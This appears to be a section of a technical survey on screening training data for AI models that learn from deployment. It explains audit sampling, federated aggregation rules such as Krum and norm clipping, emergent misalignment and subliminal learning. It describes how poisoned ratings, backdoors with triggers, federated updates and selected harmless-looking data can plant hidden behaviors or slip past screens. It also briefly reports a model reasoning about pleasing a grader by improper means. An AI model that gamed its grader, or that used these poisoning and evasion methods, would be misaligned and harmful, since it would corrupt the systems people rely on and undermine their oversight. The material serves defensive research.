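Suppose 250 poisoned items are among a million candidates, or 0.025% of the total. A developer reads a random 1%, which is 10,000 items. Each poisoned item has a 99% chance of being left out, so the chance that the audit misses all of them is

0.99^250 ≈ 0.08, or about 8%

The developer therefore has a 92% chance of reading at least one poisoned item. But the sample contains only 2.5 poisoned items on average, and the developer still has to recognize them. A garbled document or a thumbs-up on a wrong answer could easily be an accident. If one honest item in 1,000 looks just as odd, the sample will also contain about ten odd-looking honest items.

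Repetition could reveal a backdoor, for example if the same unusual phrase keeps appearing before the same behavior. But in about 29% of audits, the sample contains at most one poisoned item, so there is no repetition to see. Even two or three are easy to overlook among 10,000 items, especially if the developer doesn't know which phrase to look for.

Random sampling works less well as the stream grows. If 250 items are still enough to poison a model that learns from 100 million, reading 10,000 at random misses all of them about 97.5% of the time. Keeping the chance of missing them all at 8% would mean reading a million items.

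Developers can also look for patterns in where data comes from. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for sudden shifts in feedback, such as a 400% increase in five-star ratings for one tool from a single region. This could expose a crude attack, but a patient attacker could spread the same ratings over many accounts and several weeks.

### False beliefs planted through ratings

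*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that user feedback can poison a model even when the model writes the responses and users only rate them. The simulated attacker controlled only the prompts and the up or down votes. The researchers mixed this feedback with ordinary preference data and used it to train Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model.

In one experiment, an attacker tried to make a model treat an invented animal called a wag as real. Poisoned feedback made up 10% of 2,000 training examples. The model chose the false claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and in 51% or 65% afterward, depending on the version of the attack. An attacker who could also write the responses reached 97%. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only general ability would not have noticed the attack.

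In another experiment, on false financial news, the model chose the false answer 34% of the time before the attack. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the rate rose to 73%. As in the work by Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while most ordinary feedback concerns other matters and doesn't counteract them.

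However, multiple-choice questions exaggerate the danger. When the researchers asked open questions about the invented animal or the financial news, the model usually reverted to its original answers. In a preliminary test where 5,000 poisoned examples made up half of the training data, only 16% of its open answers contained the false content. The attack worked much better on programming. With 200 poisoned examples, the model wrote code that skipped a standard security check in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suspect that it is easier to make a model favor something it can already do than to teach it a new fact that contradicts what it has learned.

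The experiments used small models and had no defenses against fraudulent accounts, so the success rates may not apply to a commercial service.

### Clean data that strengthens poison

A developer might test a suspicious batch by training a copy of the model on that batch alone. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which a poisoned batch would pass this test. The poisoned data had little effect by itself but created a backdoor when the researchers added clean data of the same kind.

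In their main experiment, the poison was 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of Qwen3-8B that had been instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but every prompt mentioned a user named Michael. A model trained only on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists that the original model had written for users with other names or no name. A model trained on the combined set answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never for the other names they tested. Longer training on the poison alone did not produce this effect.

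The same thing happened with three other kinds of data:

| Poisoned data | Behavior measured when the trigger is present | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated bird names | Answers like a person from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that cheat on a task's grading | Gives misaligned answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Mislabeled images of digits | Mistakes other digits for a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

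The second row involves a safety technique called inoculation prompting. During training, developers add an instruction that openly asks for an unwanted behavior, so that the model will not show the behavior without the instruction. In this experiment, the instruction became the trigger. Under a normal prompt, the model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time, close to the rate before training.

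Clarke and colleagues attribute the effect to what the model associates with the unwanted trait, answering in German. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (Michael) always appear together, so the model can link German to either one. Training favors the task because it is more prominent. An ordinary conversation about Michael doesn't include that task, so the model answers in English. The clean lists contain the task without the trait, which makes the trigger the better predictor of German.

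They express this in a simple formula for the share of the trait that appears in ordinary conversations containing the trigger:

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is their similarity, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task (a) and to the trigger (c). With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples with q = 1 raises L to 76%, while adding unrelated data, with q = 0, leaves it at 3%. With only 100 poisoned examples, even 100,000 closely matched clean ones give just 6%. The formula doesn't explain why another small model learned the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones.

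Apart from the image classifier, the experiments used two small language models and poison the researchers built themselves. Still, a system that learns from deployment would often meet the conditions for the effect, because honest users supply plenty of clean data similar to an attacker's. A trial on the full mixture would resemble the real update more closely than a trial on the suspicious batch alone. Clarke and colleagues mixed the poisoned and clean data in a single training run, so it remains unknown whether clean data in a later update can activate poison admitted earlier.

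## Screening updates in federated learning

In federated learning, the server has to screen updates from users' devices without seeing the data behind them. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated learning for private data such as the messages people type on their phones. Each update the server screens is often millions of numbers long.

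### A round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds, each with four steps:

1. The server picks a random group of devices and sends them the current model.
2. Each device trains its copy on its own data, usually for several passes.
3. Each device sends back its new weights, or the difference between the new weights and the old ones.
4. The server averages the results, giving more weight to devices with more data.

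If device k has n_k training examples and ends with weights w_k, and the selected devices have N examples in total, then

new weights = sum over devices of (n_k ÷ N) × w_k

Suppose one device has 300 examples and moves a weight to 1.4, while another has 100 examples and moves it to 1.8. The new weight is 0.75 × 1.4 + 0.25 × 1.8 = 1.5.

Sending data over a phone connection is slow, so McMahan and colleagues let each device take many training steps before sending an update. This reduced the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. It also means the server receives only the total change to the model, not the individual steps.

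Users write about different things, in different languages and amounts, so updates from honest users differ widely. This makes it hard for the server to tell a malicious update from an unusual one.

### Secure aggregation

Updates can reveal private data. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple model that represents a text by the words it contains. The nonzero parts of its gradient show exactly which words the user typed.

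Secure aggregation prevents this by letting the server learn only the sum of the updates. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) describes the original method, in which each pair of devices agrees on a random number that one adds and the other subtracts. Suppose devices A, B and C have the updates 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. A and B agree on 4, A and C on 7, and B and C on 5. The server receives

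A: 0.9 + 4 + 7 = 11.9

B: 1.0 − 4 + 5 = 2.0

C: 1.1 − 7 − 5 = −10.9

The three numbers add up to 3.0, the correct sum, but none of them reveals the update behind it.

The same protection also hides an attacker's updates. *CQSA* (2026) points out that a server is less able to detect bad updates when it cannot see them individually. If the sum looks wrong, the server cannot identify which device caused the problem. A developer who wants to inspect updates therefore has to give up some privacy or find a way to check them while they remain hidden.

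### Rules that resist outliers

Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, through malice or malfunction. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that one Byzantine participant can move a plain or weighted average to any value. Robust rules replace or modify the average. In the formulas below, the server has n updates, u₁ to u_n.

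The coordinate-wise median treats each weight separately and takes the middle value:

new change to weight j = median of the n proposed changes to weight j

The trimmed mean also treats each weight separately. It discards the m largest and m smallest values and averages the other n − 2m.

Norm clipping limits the length of each update before averaging. The length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With a limit τ, the server replaces each update u by

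u × min(1, τ ÷ length of u)

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, selects one whole update. The developer assumes that at most f participants are Byzantine, and Krum gives each update the score

score of u_i = sum of squared distances from u_i to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbors

Krum applies the update with the lowest score to the model. It ignores distant updates when computing scores because two colluding participants could otherwise get one of their own updates selected. Krum requires n > 2f + 2, so it needs at least five participants to tolerate one Byzantine participant.

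Suppose five devices propose changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.05, 1.1 and 8.0 to a single weight. The mean is 2.41, more than twice what any of the first four devices proposed. The median is 1.05, and so is the trimmed mean with m = 1. Norm clipping with a limit of 2 turns the 8.0 into 2.0 and gives an average of 1.21. For Krum with f = 1, each update has 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 nearest neighbors:

| Update | Two nearest neighbors | Krum score |
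|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.05 | 0.0325 |
| 1.0 | 1.05 and 0.9 (tied with 1.1) | 0.0125 |
| 1.05 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.0050 |
| 1.1 | 1.05 and 1.0 | 0.0125 |
| 8.0 | 1.1 and 1.05 | 95.9125 |

Krum selects 1.05.

Blanchard and colleagues proved that the update chosen by Krum points, on average, in roughly the direction that lowers the loss. The proof assumes that honest participants draw their data from the same source and that their updates are fairly accurate. With five participants, one of them Byzantine, the true gradient must be more than about 4.2 times as long as the typical error in an honest update. Data on users' phones does not all come from the same source, and the phones' updates may well be too inaccurate for the proof to apply.

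### Malicious updates that fit in and honest ones that don't

If the fifth device had sent 1.02 instead of 8.0, Krum would have selected its update, with a score of 0.0013. With a single weight, this does little harm, because 1.02 is close to what the honest devices sent. With millions of weights, an update can be close to the honest ones overall and still contain a substantial change that appears in none of them.

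Suppose honest updates scatter independently around a common average, with standard deviation σ in each of d weights. Two honest updates are then typically σ√(2d) apart. An update equal to the average plus a shift of length s in one direction is about √(dσ² + s²) from each honest update, which is closer than they are to each other whenever s is less than σ√d. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used an adapter with 16,777,216 trainable weights, for which √d is 4,096. The shift could therefore be thousands of times larger than the honest variation in that direction. If it is spread evenly over all the weights, each one moves by less than a standard deviation, so the median and trimmed mean would not flag it either. Real updates do not scatter this neatly, but the calculation shows that the distance between updates can reveal very little about any one direction.

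Robust rules also discard honest contributions. Suppose two of five users write in a dialect, and their updates raise a certain weight by 1 while the other three users' updates leave it unchanged. The average change is 0.4, but the median is 0, so the model learns nothing from the two users. This matters for word prediction, where a device may update the weights for a word only if its owner has used that word. Taking the median then discards the updates for any word that fewer than half of the users typed.

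Screening can greatly reduce accuracy even without an attack. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) found that using the median to combine updates lowered a word-prediction model's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2%. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) compared rules for combining updates on an image task with 1,000 clients (participating devices or organizations) whose data differed. Plain averaging, norm clipping and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6% accuracy, and the median reached 84.2%. Krum reached only 46.9%, because it uses one client's update and discards the rest. Multi-Krum, which averages several selected updates, reached 86.2%.

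### The first federated backdoors

Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that one participant could plant a backdoor in a federated model in a single round of training. They trained an image classifier with 100 participants and a word-prediction model with about 80,000. One backdoor made the classifier label cars with racing stripes as birds, and another made the word-prediction model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

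Immediately after the attacker's round, the model's accuracy on the backdoor task reached almost 100%, while its accuracy on ordinary inputs was unaffected. The backdoor then faded as honest users trained the model further. Backdoors planted in early rounds disappeared quickly, but those planted when the model had nearly converged tended to last. A deployed model that keeps learning is in this later stage most of the time.

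In word prediction, an attacker who participated repeatedly needed to control 8 of the 80,000 participants to reach 50% backdoor accuracy, while one who could poison the training data but not change the updates directly needed at least 400. Krum made the attack easier, because an attacker who controlled a very small share of the participants could get their update selected with high probability. Norm clipping combined with random noise, as used in differential privacy, weakened the backdoors, but settings strict enough to stop them also greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy.

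### Attacks under production conditions

Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of them at Google, argued that earlier work had assumed implausibly powerful attackers. Studies commonly let the attacker control 20% to 50% of clients. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. The team estimated that an attacker could realistically poison the data on at most 0.1% of devices, or take over the training software on at most 0.01%.

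At those levels, plain averaging was fairly robust. Poisoned data on 0.1% of devices reduced accuracy on the image task from 86.6% to 85.1%, and direct manipulation of updates from 0.01% of devices reduced it to 82.9%. Direct manipulation reduced accuracy more on a dataset of shopping records, from 85.4% to 76.4%. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, accuracy generally fell by less than one percentage point, even with 1% of devices compromised. Limiting how much data each device could contribute also worked well against poisoned data.

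Norm clipping took much less computation than Multi-Krum because it examines each update once, whereas Multi-Krum compares every pair. With 5,000 updates in a round, Multi-Krum makes about 12.5 million comparisons between lists that may each contain millions of numbers.

Part of the protection came from random selection. If 0.01% of devices are compromised and the server picks 50 for a round, the chance of picking at least one compromised device is 0.5%. Shejwalkar and colleagues used rounds of 25 to 50 devices in these experiments but note that production systems may use up to 5,000, which would raise the chance to 39%. Plain averaging would be more vulnerable in rounds that large than the experiments suggest, although norm clipping would still limit the damage.

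These results do not rule out the backdoors that Bagdasaryan and colleagues found, because Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only attacks that lower general accuracy, and a backdoor can work without lowering it. The 8 compromised participants out of 80,000 are 0.01% of the total, which is within the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

### Checking updates that stay hidden

Secure aggregation works naturally with averages because an average needs only a sum. A median requires comparing individual values, and Krum requires the distances between updates. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) says it is still unclear whether the median, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum can work with existing secure aggregation methods.

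One approach is to show the server only what the screening rule needs. *FORTA* (2025) adapts Krum to use the differences between pairs of updates, with random noise added. The server can then choose updates without seeing any of them directly, and it adds up the chosen ones securely.

Norm clipping is easier to combine with privacy because the length of an update can be checked without reference to the others. *PVBRF-ID* (2026), a design for detecting intrusions in oilfield networks, divides each update between two servers. They learn which updates passed the checks and the sum of those that did, but not the individual updates. If each accepted update has length at most B, then f malicious participants among a accepted ones can move the average by at most

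f × B ÷ a

If 2 of 50 accepted updates are malicious, the limit on how far they can move the weights is 4% of B. The design's security arguments are sketches that assume ideal cryptographic components. Even with complete proofs, the design would limit only the size of the change to the weights, and a small change can still introduce a backdoor.

### Federated fine-tuning of language models

When participants fine-tune a language model together, they usually train only an adapter. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, tested an attack in which three of ten clients trained on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, repeated this kind of attack on a newer model. Both measured how often a judge model rated the responses to harmful requests as safe:

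| Condition | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 66.2% | 75.8% |
| Plain averaging, attack | 26.0% | 14.8% |
| Median, attack | 23.9% | not reported |
| Trimmed mean, attack | 26.4% | 11.4% |
| Krum (left) or Multi-Krum (right), attack | 27.9% | 20.6% |

None of the robust rules restored more than a small part of the lost safety. Ye, Chai and colleagues suggest that this is because honest and malicious clients teach the model similar things. Training on ordinary or harmful conversations rewards direct, detailed answers. In a test with five datasets, the malicious updates did not form a visible group, and Krum gave two honest clients no weight.

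Their own defense was to repair the model after the last round. The server fine-tuned it on 1,000 generated examples of safe refusals and ordinary helpful answers, which raised the share of safe responses from 26.0% to 84.2%. The server does not need to inspect individual updates, so this defense is compatible with secure aggregation. However, the developer has to know which behavior to repair, so a backdoor with an unknown trigger might survive.

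Tao and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier to recognize harmful updates. They ran simulated training on harmful and harmless data, labeled the resulting updates, and taught the classifier to distinguish them by the changes in the adapter's first layer. During real training, the server gave less weight to clients whose updates looked harmful. The best version raised the share of safe responses to 77.1%, slightly above the level without an attack, and total training time grew by only about 3%.

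The conditions favored the classifier. Its training data came from the same collections as the attack data, though not from the same examples. It also requires every client to start from the same random adapter weights, and it may need retraining for each new model. Two of the three versions became less precise as the shared model changed, so Tao and colleagues stopped updating client ratings after 20 rounds. The best version avoids this problem with a second adapter that each client trains only for inspection, but a malicious client could presumably train that adapter on harmless data.

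Chen and colleagues observe that malicious updates may be more alike than honest ones, because clients planting the same backdoor all push the model in the same direction while honest clients pursue different goals. Their method links clients whose updates point in similar directions, describes each client by its position in the resulting network, and excludes those whose positions differ from the majority's. Krum does nearly the opposite, since it favors updates that are close to others.

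With ten clients, up to four of them malicious, the method detected 95.5% of malicious updates and wrongly flagged 2.33% of honest ones. In one test on Llama 2, a backdoor that produced negative answers worked 92% of the time under plain averaging, 84% and 94% under two older defenses, and never under the method. Some other backdoors still worked some of the time, including one that made the model refuse requests 18% of the time.

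The same error rates would be a problem in a large public system. If 10 of 10,000 updates were malicious, the method would catch nine or ten of them but also reject about 233 honest ones. It might catch fewer malicious updates, because it looks for groups of matching updates, and a round with only one malicious client has no such group. All these experiments resemble a small group of organizations more than a keyboard with a billion users, and they don't show how language models fare when attackers are rare.

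A federated model can also acquire a backdoor when every client is honest. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) scattered poisoned examples through the data of ordinary clients, as might happen when people train on text from public sources. With 10% of the data poisoned, the backdoors worked in 93% to more than 99% of tests on two models with 7 billion weights. With 2% poisoned, they still worked more than 70% of the time.

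Krum kept the backdoor's success near zero as long as fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data. It failed once most of them did, because the clean updates were then the outliers. Zhao and colleagues also found that the poisoned updates stood out only while the model was learning the backdoor. After that, clients with poisoned data sent much the same updates as the other clients, so a screen introduced at that stage has little to detect.

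*FedDetox* (2026) proposes filtering the data on each device before training, so the text can be screened without leaving the device. This protects honest users from bad data they have picked up by accident, but an attacker who controls a device can switch the filter off.

### Distance and behavior

Median, trimmed mean, norm clipping and Krum all measure how large or unusual an update is, but an update's effect on behavior depends on which weights it changes. Suppose a behavior measure rises by 2 for each unit increase in one weight and does not depend on another, and the honest updates are spread evenly around (1, 1). An update of (1.1, 1) raises the measure by 0.2 more than the average update does, while (1, 1.1) raises it by the same amount as the average. Both updates have the same length and the same distance from the average, so norm clipping and Krum treat them alike.

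Tao and colleagues' classifier did better because its labeled examples showed which changes had accompanied harmful training. The server could learn this without seeing any user's data, but only for kinds of harm the developer had already simulated.

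## Screening by content, and harmless-looking data that gets through

A developer who has the data, rather than only updates computed from it, can check each example's content before training on it. Developers already do this with ordinary training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, lists deduplication and classification among the company's data-cleaning methods. Content checks work well when harmful data looks harmful. But several experiments, and at least one released model, show that data can also affect a model in ways its content does not reveal.

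### From source checks to model judges

A content screen can run its cheapest checks first, so that the expensive ones have less to read:

| Screen | What it catches | What gets past it | Cost per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and account checks | New or linked accounts, sudden bursts of ratings | Patient attackers, harmful data from honest users | under $1 |
| Duplicate removal | Copied or lightly edited text | The same message in fresh wording | under $1 |
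| Rules | Passwords, slurs, malformed records | Anything the rules' author did not foresee | under $1 |
| Trained classifier | Familiar kinds of harm, even when reworded | New kinds of harm | about $1 |
| Language model as judge | False claims, insecure code, ratings that don't fit the response | Effects with no visible sign in the text | about $10,000 |

These are rough estimates for conversations of 1,000 tokens. The first three checks might each take up to 10 milliseconds of processor time per conversation, or about 14 cents per million if a processor core costs 5 cents an hour. A classifier with 100 million weights needs about 200 billion arithmetic operations per conversation. A graphics processor that performs 100 trillion a second and costs $2 an hour would finish a million conversations in just over half an hour. For the judge, ActuIA's *Claude Opus 4.8* gives launch prices of $5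 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. With 500 tokens of instructions and a 100-token verdict, one judgment costs

1,500 × $0.000005 + 100 × $0.000025 = $0.01

Duplicate removal needs more care with deployment experience than with web pages. A program can find near copies by comparing short sequences of words. If two messages each contain 50 different five-word sequences and share 40 of them, there are 60 distinct sequences in total, so the overlap is 40 ÷ 60, or 67%. Removing near copies limits how much one repeated message can influence an update. But a hundred users who hit the same fault will send similar complaints, and deleting all but one hides how common the fault is.

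A classifier and a judge work best together. Suppose 250 poisoned items are among a million candidates, as in the earlier audit example, and a classifier flags 90% of the poisoned items and 1% of the honest ones. The judge then reads about 10,200 items for about $100. Even if the judge makes no mistakes, the 25 poisoned items the classifier missed will get through. That may be good enough, since the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents failed with 100. But this calculation holds only if the classifier has learned to recognize this kind of poison.

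Anthropic used language models to review several hundred thousand transcripts sampled from across Opus 4.8's reinforcement learning. Tools built on Opus 4.7 summarized the transcripts and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behavior, and researchers read summaries and related transcripts. In roughly one training episode in 1,000, the model considered how it might please a grader by means that did not fit the purpose of the task. The review took place alongside training, so it served more to notice problems than to decide which data to admit.

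Judges do much worse when the text contains no sign of the effect. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a keyword filter and a GPT-4o judge on four datasets that shift a model's preferences. Training on one of them, with 8,747 examples, raised the rate at which Qwen3-14B named Ronald Reagan as its favorite leader from 9.4% to 98.4%. Both screens scored every dataset at zero, the same as normal data. The test was harsh because people and language models had already removed anything that looked related to the target, but it shows that repeating the same kinds of check adds no protection. A prediction based on the model's activations did show a rise.

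### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley and colleagues found that training on narrowly bad data can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced this result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They trained models on these answers, tested them on 44 prompts, and counted a response as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.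 When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct answers did not become misaligned.

A competent judge would recognize most of this data as bad, but might treat that as a quality problem to weigh against whatever else the data teaches. Subtly wrong answers, which are harder to spot, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Part of that difference may come from the grading, which excluded absurd answers. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers, so more of their answers were excluded.

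The effect usually required a lot of bad data. When the OpenAI team mixed correct and incorrect answers, broad misalignment appeared only above a threshold of incorrect data, which ranged from 25% to 75% depending on the dataset. Training on data written by people produced misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the trained model had become slightly incoherent. An ordinary stream of conversations is therefore unlikely to have this effect by accident. Rewards could be a greater risk. The reasoning model o3-mini also became misaligned when the team trained it with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, even though a reward contains far less information than a written answer.

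The same data can affect different models differently. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding that in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, only versions specialized for programming became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that training Qwen3-14B on secure code raised its share of unsafe responses from 40.75% to 47.85%, while insecure code raised it to 45.40%. The difference is small, but a screen that admitted the secure code and rejected the insecure code would not have made this model safer.

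Good data can at least appear to repair the damage. The OpenAI team found that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), after training on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behavior, a model gave misaligned answers to ordinary test questions only 0.1% of the time. But when a system prompt placed the model in a coding context, it again gave substantially misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. If deployment experience follows the same pattern, later data from honest users could keep an earlier mistake from showing up in tests without removing it.

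### Lists of numbers and old bird names

Insecure code is visibly bad, but a model can also pass on a trait through data that appears unrelated to it, which is called subliminal learning. Syla and Li (2026), in *Lecture 20*, describe the best-known experiment. A teacher model is told that it loves owls and then continues random-looking lists of numbers. A student model trained on these lists, which never mention owls, becomes significantly more likely to name the owl as its favorite animal. Clarke and colleagues used the same principle in the number lists that taught a model to answer in German.

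In the original experiment, the teacher and student were both copies of GPT-4.1. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that ordinary-looking text also transferred positive sentiment toward targets such as Catholicism, New York City and Stalin between different model families, so a developer can't rely on avoiding the effect by refusing text from copies of the model being trained.

A candidate's effect can also depend on training settings that don't appear in the data. According to *subliminal learning happens at every rank*, repeating the same 10,000 number lists cannot replace using more unique lists, and small adapters need far fewer unique lists than large ones to pick up a trait. But with pairs of responses in which one is preferred, larger adapters pick up more of the trait.

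Plain factual data can have surprising effects too. Ye and colleagues recount that training a model on outdated bird names leads it to behave as if it were living in the 19th century, for example when asked what year it is. They count six datasets in the original work on this effect, including bird names and city names. The side effects included personas from other eras and a pro-Israel slant. A fact-checker might reject the old names as out of date, but would have no reason to expect them to change how the model answers questions about other subjects.

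### How weak correlations add up

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, propose a general mechanism. They describe a behavior by a system prompt s that would produce it, such as an instruction to love owls. Their main assumption is that two lists of numbers, or vectors, can approximate the probability that a model gives response r to prompt p under that instruction:

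log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

The vector φ(s) represents the instruction, and ψ(p, r) represents the prompt and response together. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. About 10,000 entries per vector are enough to capture much of the structure, far fewer than the number of possible texts. Syla and Li note that this structure appeared in a range of language models and emerged during pretraining.

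The difference between the vector for the instruction and the vector for no instruction gives the direction of the behavior:

v = φ(s) − φ(no instruction)

The score of a training example is how much the instruction raises the log probability of its response:

Δ = log P(r | p, s) − log P(r | p) ≈ v · ψ(p, r)

Fine-tuning makes the recorded responses more probable when no instruction is given. If the ψ vectors stay roughly fixed, training can do this only by moving φ(no instruction) toward the sum of the examples' ψ vectors. When that sum points partly along v, the model starts to behave as if it had received the instruction.

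Suppose a model that loves owls is 1% more likely to write each of 10,000 number lists than one that doesn't. Each list's score is log(1.01), or about 0.01, which is far too small for a reader or a judge to notice. But the scores add up to about 100, so the model that loves owls is about 10⁴³ times more likely to produce the whole dataset. If the scores were +0.01 or −0.01 at random, their sum would typically be about 1 in either direction. Selection explains the difference, because a teacher that loves owls tends to write lists with positive scores, whereas an unselected collection contains both kinds.

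If so, someone could create the effect by selecting from existing data, without writing anything new. Aden-Ali and colleagues tested this on preference data, in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected response. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the preferred response's score, then kept the fraction of pairs with the highest results. They also removed examples directly related to the target behavior. In one experiment, the selected data contained no Spanish, yet a model trained on it answered in Spanish. Other selections produced a preference for an animal or the persona of an evil ruler, and the effects carried over to other model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) applied this selection method to ordinary preference data, and every student model it tested became more sycophantic or misaligned than one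 trained on a random selection. It also introduced a method that detects such traits.

Systems that learn from deployment collect preference data whenever users choose between responses. A group of users with a shared taste might unknowingly select for a hidden trait, and so might a language model that judges which data to keep, if it has preferences of its own. The experiments do not show that either would happen, because they selected the strongest examples for a known target.

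Scoring an example requires running the model on it twice, with and without the instruction, and needs no gradients. A developer could add up a batch's scores before admitting it, but only for behaviors they have thought to describe. The calculation would also rely on the approximation holding for that model and training method. Aden-Ali and colleagues note that selection may work less well on ordinary fine-tuning data, which is often less diverse than preference data.

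Attackers can make training data that looks harmless but has harmful effects on the model. Draganov and colleagues showed that poisoned data can survive defenses applied to the dataset. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model given enough attempts could produce harmful training data that passed a safety screen.

### The persona explanation

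A rival explanation is that training changes which character the model plays. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of writer. Someone who gives dangerous medical advice is unlikely to be a conscientious assistant, and someone who uses obsolete bird names may well be writing in the 19th century. Training on text from such a writer makes the model resemble that writer in other ways too.

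Narrow evidence can change a model's broad judgment about who is speaking. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 999 that the speaker is a malicious character rather than an honest one, and the malicious character is twice as likely as the honest one to give each insecure answer. After ten such answers, the odds are 1,024 (2¹⁰) to 999, or about even. Real training does not update odds this neatly.

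The OpenAI team looked for such a character inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They examined the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity rose most after training on bad data, and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most influential one represented a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the models trained on bad data. Some reasoning models trained to give wrong answers also mentioned an alternative persona, such as a "bad boy", in their written reasoning.

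This is good evidence that a persona feature helps cause emergent misalignment, but it doesn't explain why training produces a broad change when a narrow one would fit the data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that if an extra penalty discourages broader changes, a model can learn to misbehave only on the training subject. Without the penalty, training favors the broad change because it reaches a lower loss and withstands small disturbances better.

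The persona account fits lists of numbers less naturally, since no reader would recognize an owl lover from them. The log-linear account explains those lists easily, but it does not by itself predict which of many possible directions will dominate when no one has selected the data. Both accounts could be right, since a persona could be one direction v that is especially prominent. Ye and colleagues also list ordinary data-dependent learning among the proposed explanations, and argue that deciding between the theories requires many more examples. The persona account at least suggests that screeners ask who would have written a candidate, as well as whether it is acceptable. Frontier models are already better than machine learning researchers at guessing side effects from data.

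### Accidental patterns in good data

Training data can have unwanted effects even without bad examples or hidden signals. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chunky Post-Training* that developers assemble post-training data from separate datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach one behavior. The model can learn to associate that behavior with any incidental features of the chunk, such as a style of wording. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect, then gave the correct answer as 5 + 8 = 13.

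Murray and colleagues traced several such faults in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released its training data. The model sometimes responds to formal language with unrequested code. The word "elucidate", for example, appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset. The model also sometimes says that the research institute Ai2, which made it, made other companies' models too. Just 220 of the 940,000 prompts teach Tülu 3 that Ai2 made it.

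In a third case, about 250 examples taught the model to reject false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the airplane. Every answer in the examples was correct, but the model also learned to deny that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues confirmed the cause by retraining the model with different mixtures of examples. Removing the rejections reduced this error, and so did adding examples of the model accepting true claims. In all these mixtures, the model still rejected more than 90% of false claims. The developer could therefore have kept the original examples and balanced them with true claims.

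To find this kind of fault, a developer has to look for features that occur together across the dataset. Murray and colleagues' tracing tool has a language model describe each prompt and response, then sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups. Given a faulty response, it finds the 1,000 most similar response descriptions in the training data and counts how many came from each kind of prompt. For the unwanted code, 831 of the 1,000 came from prompts with formal vocabulary.

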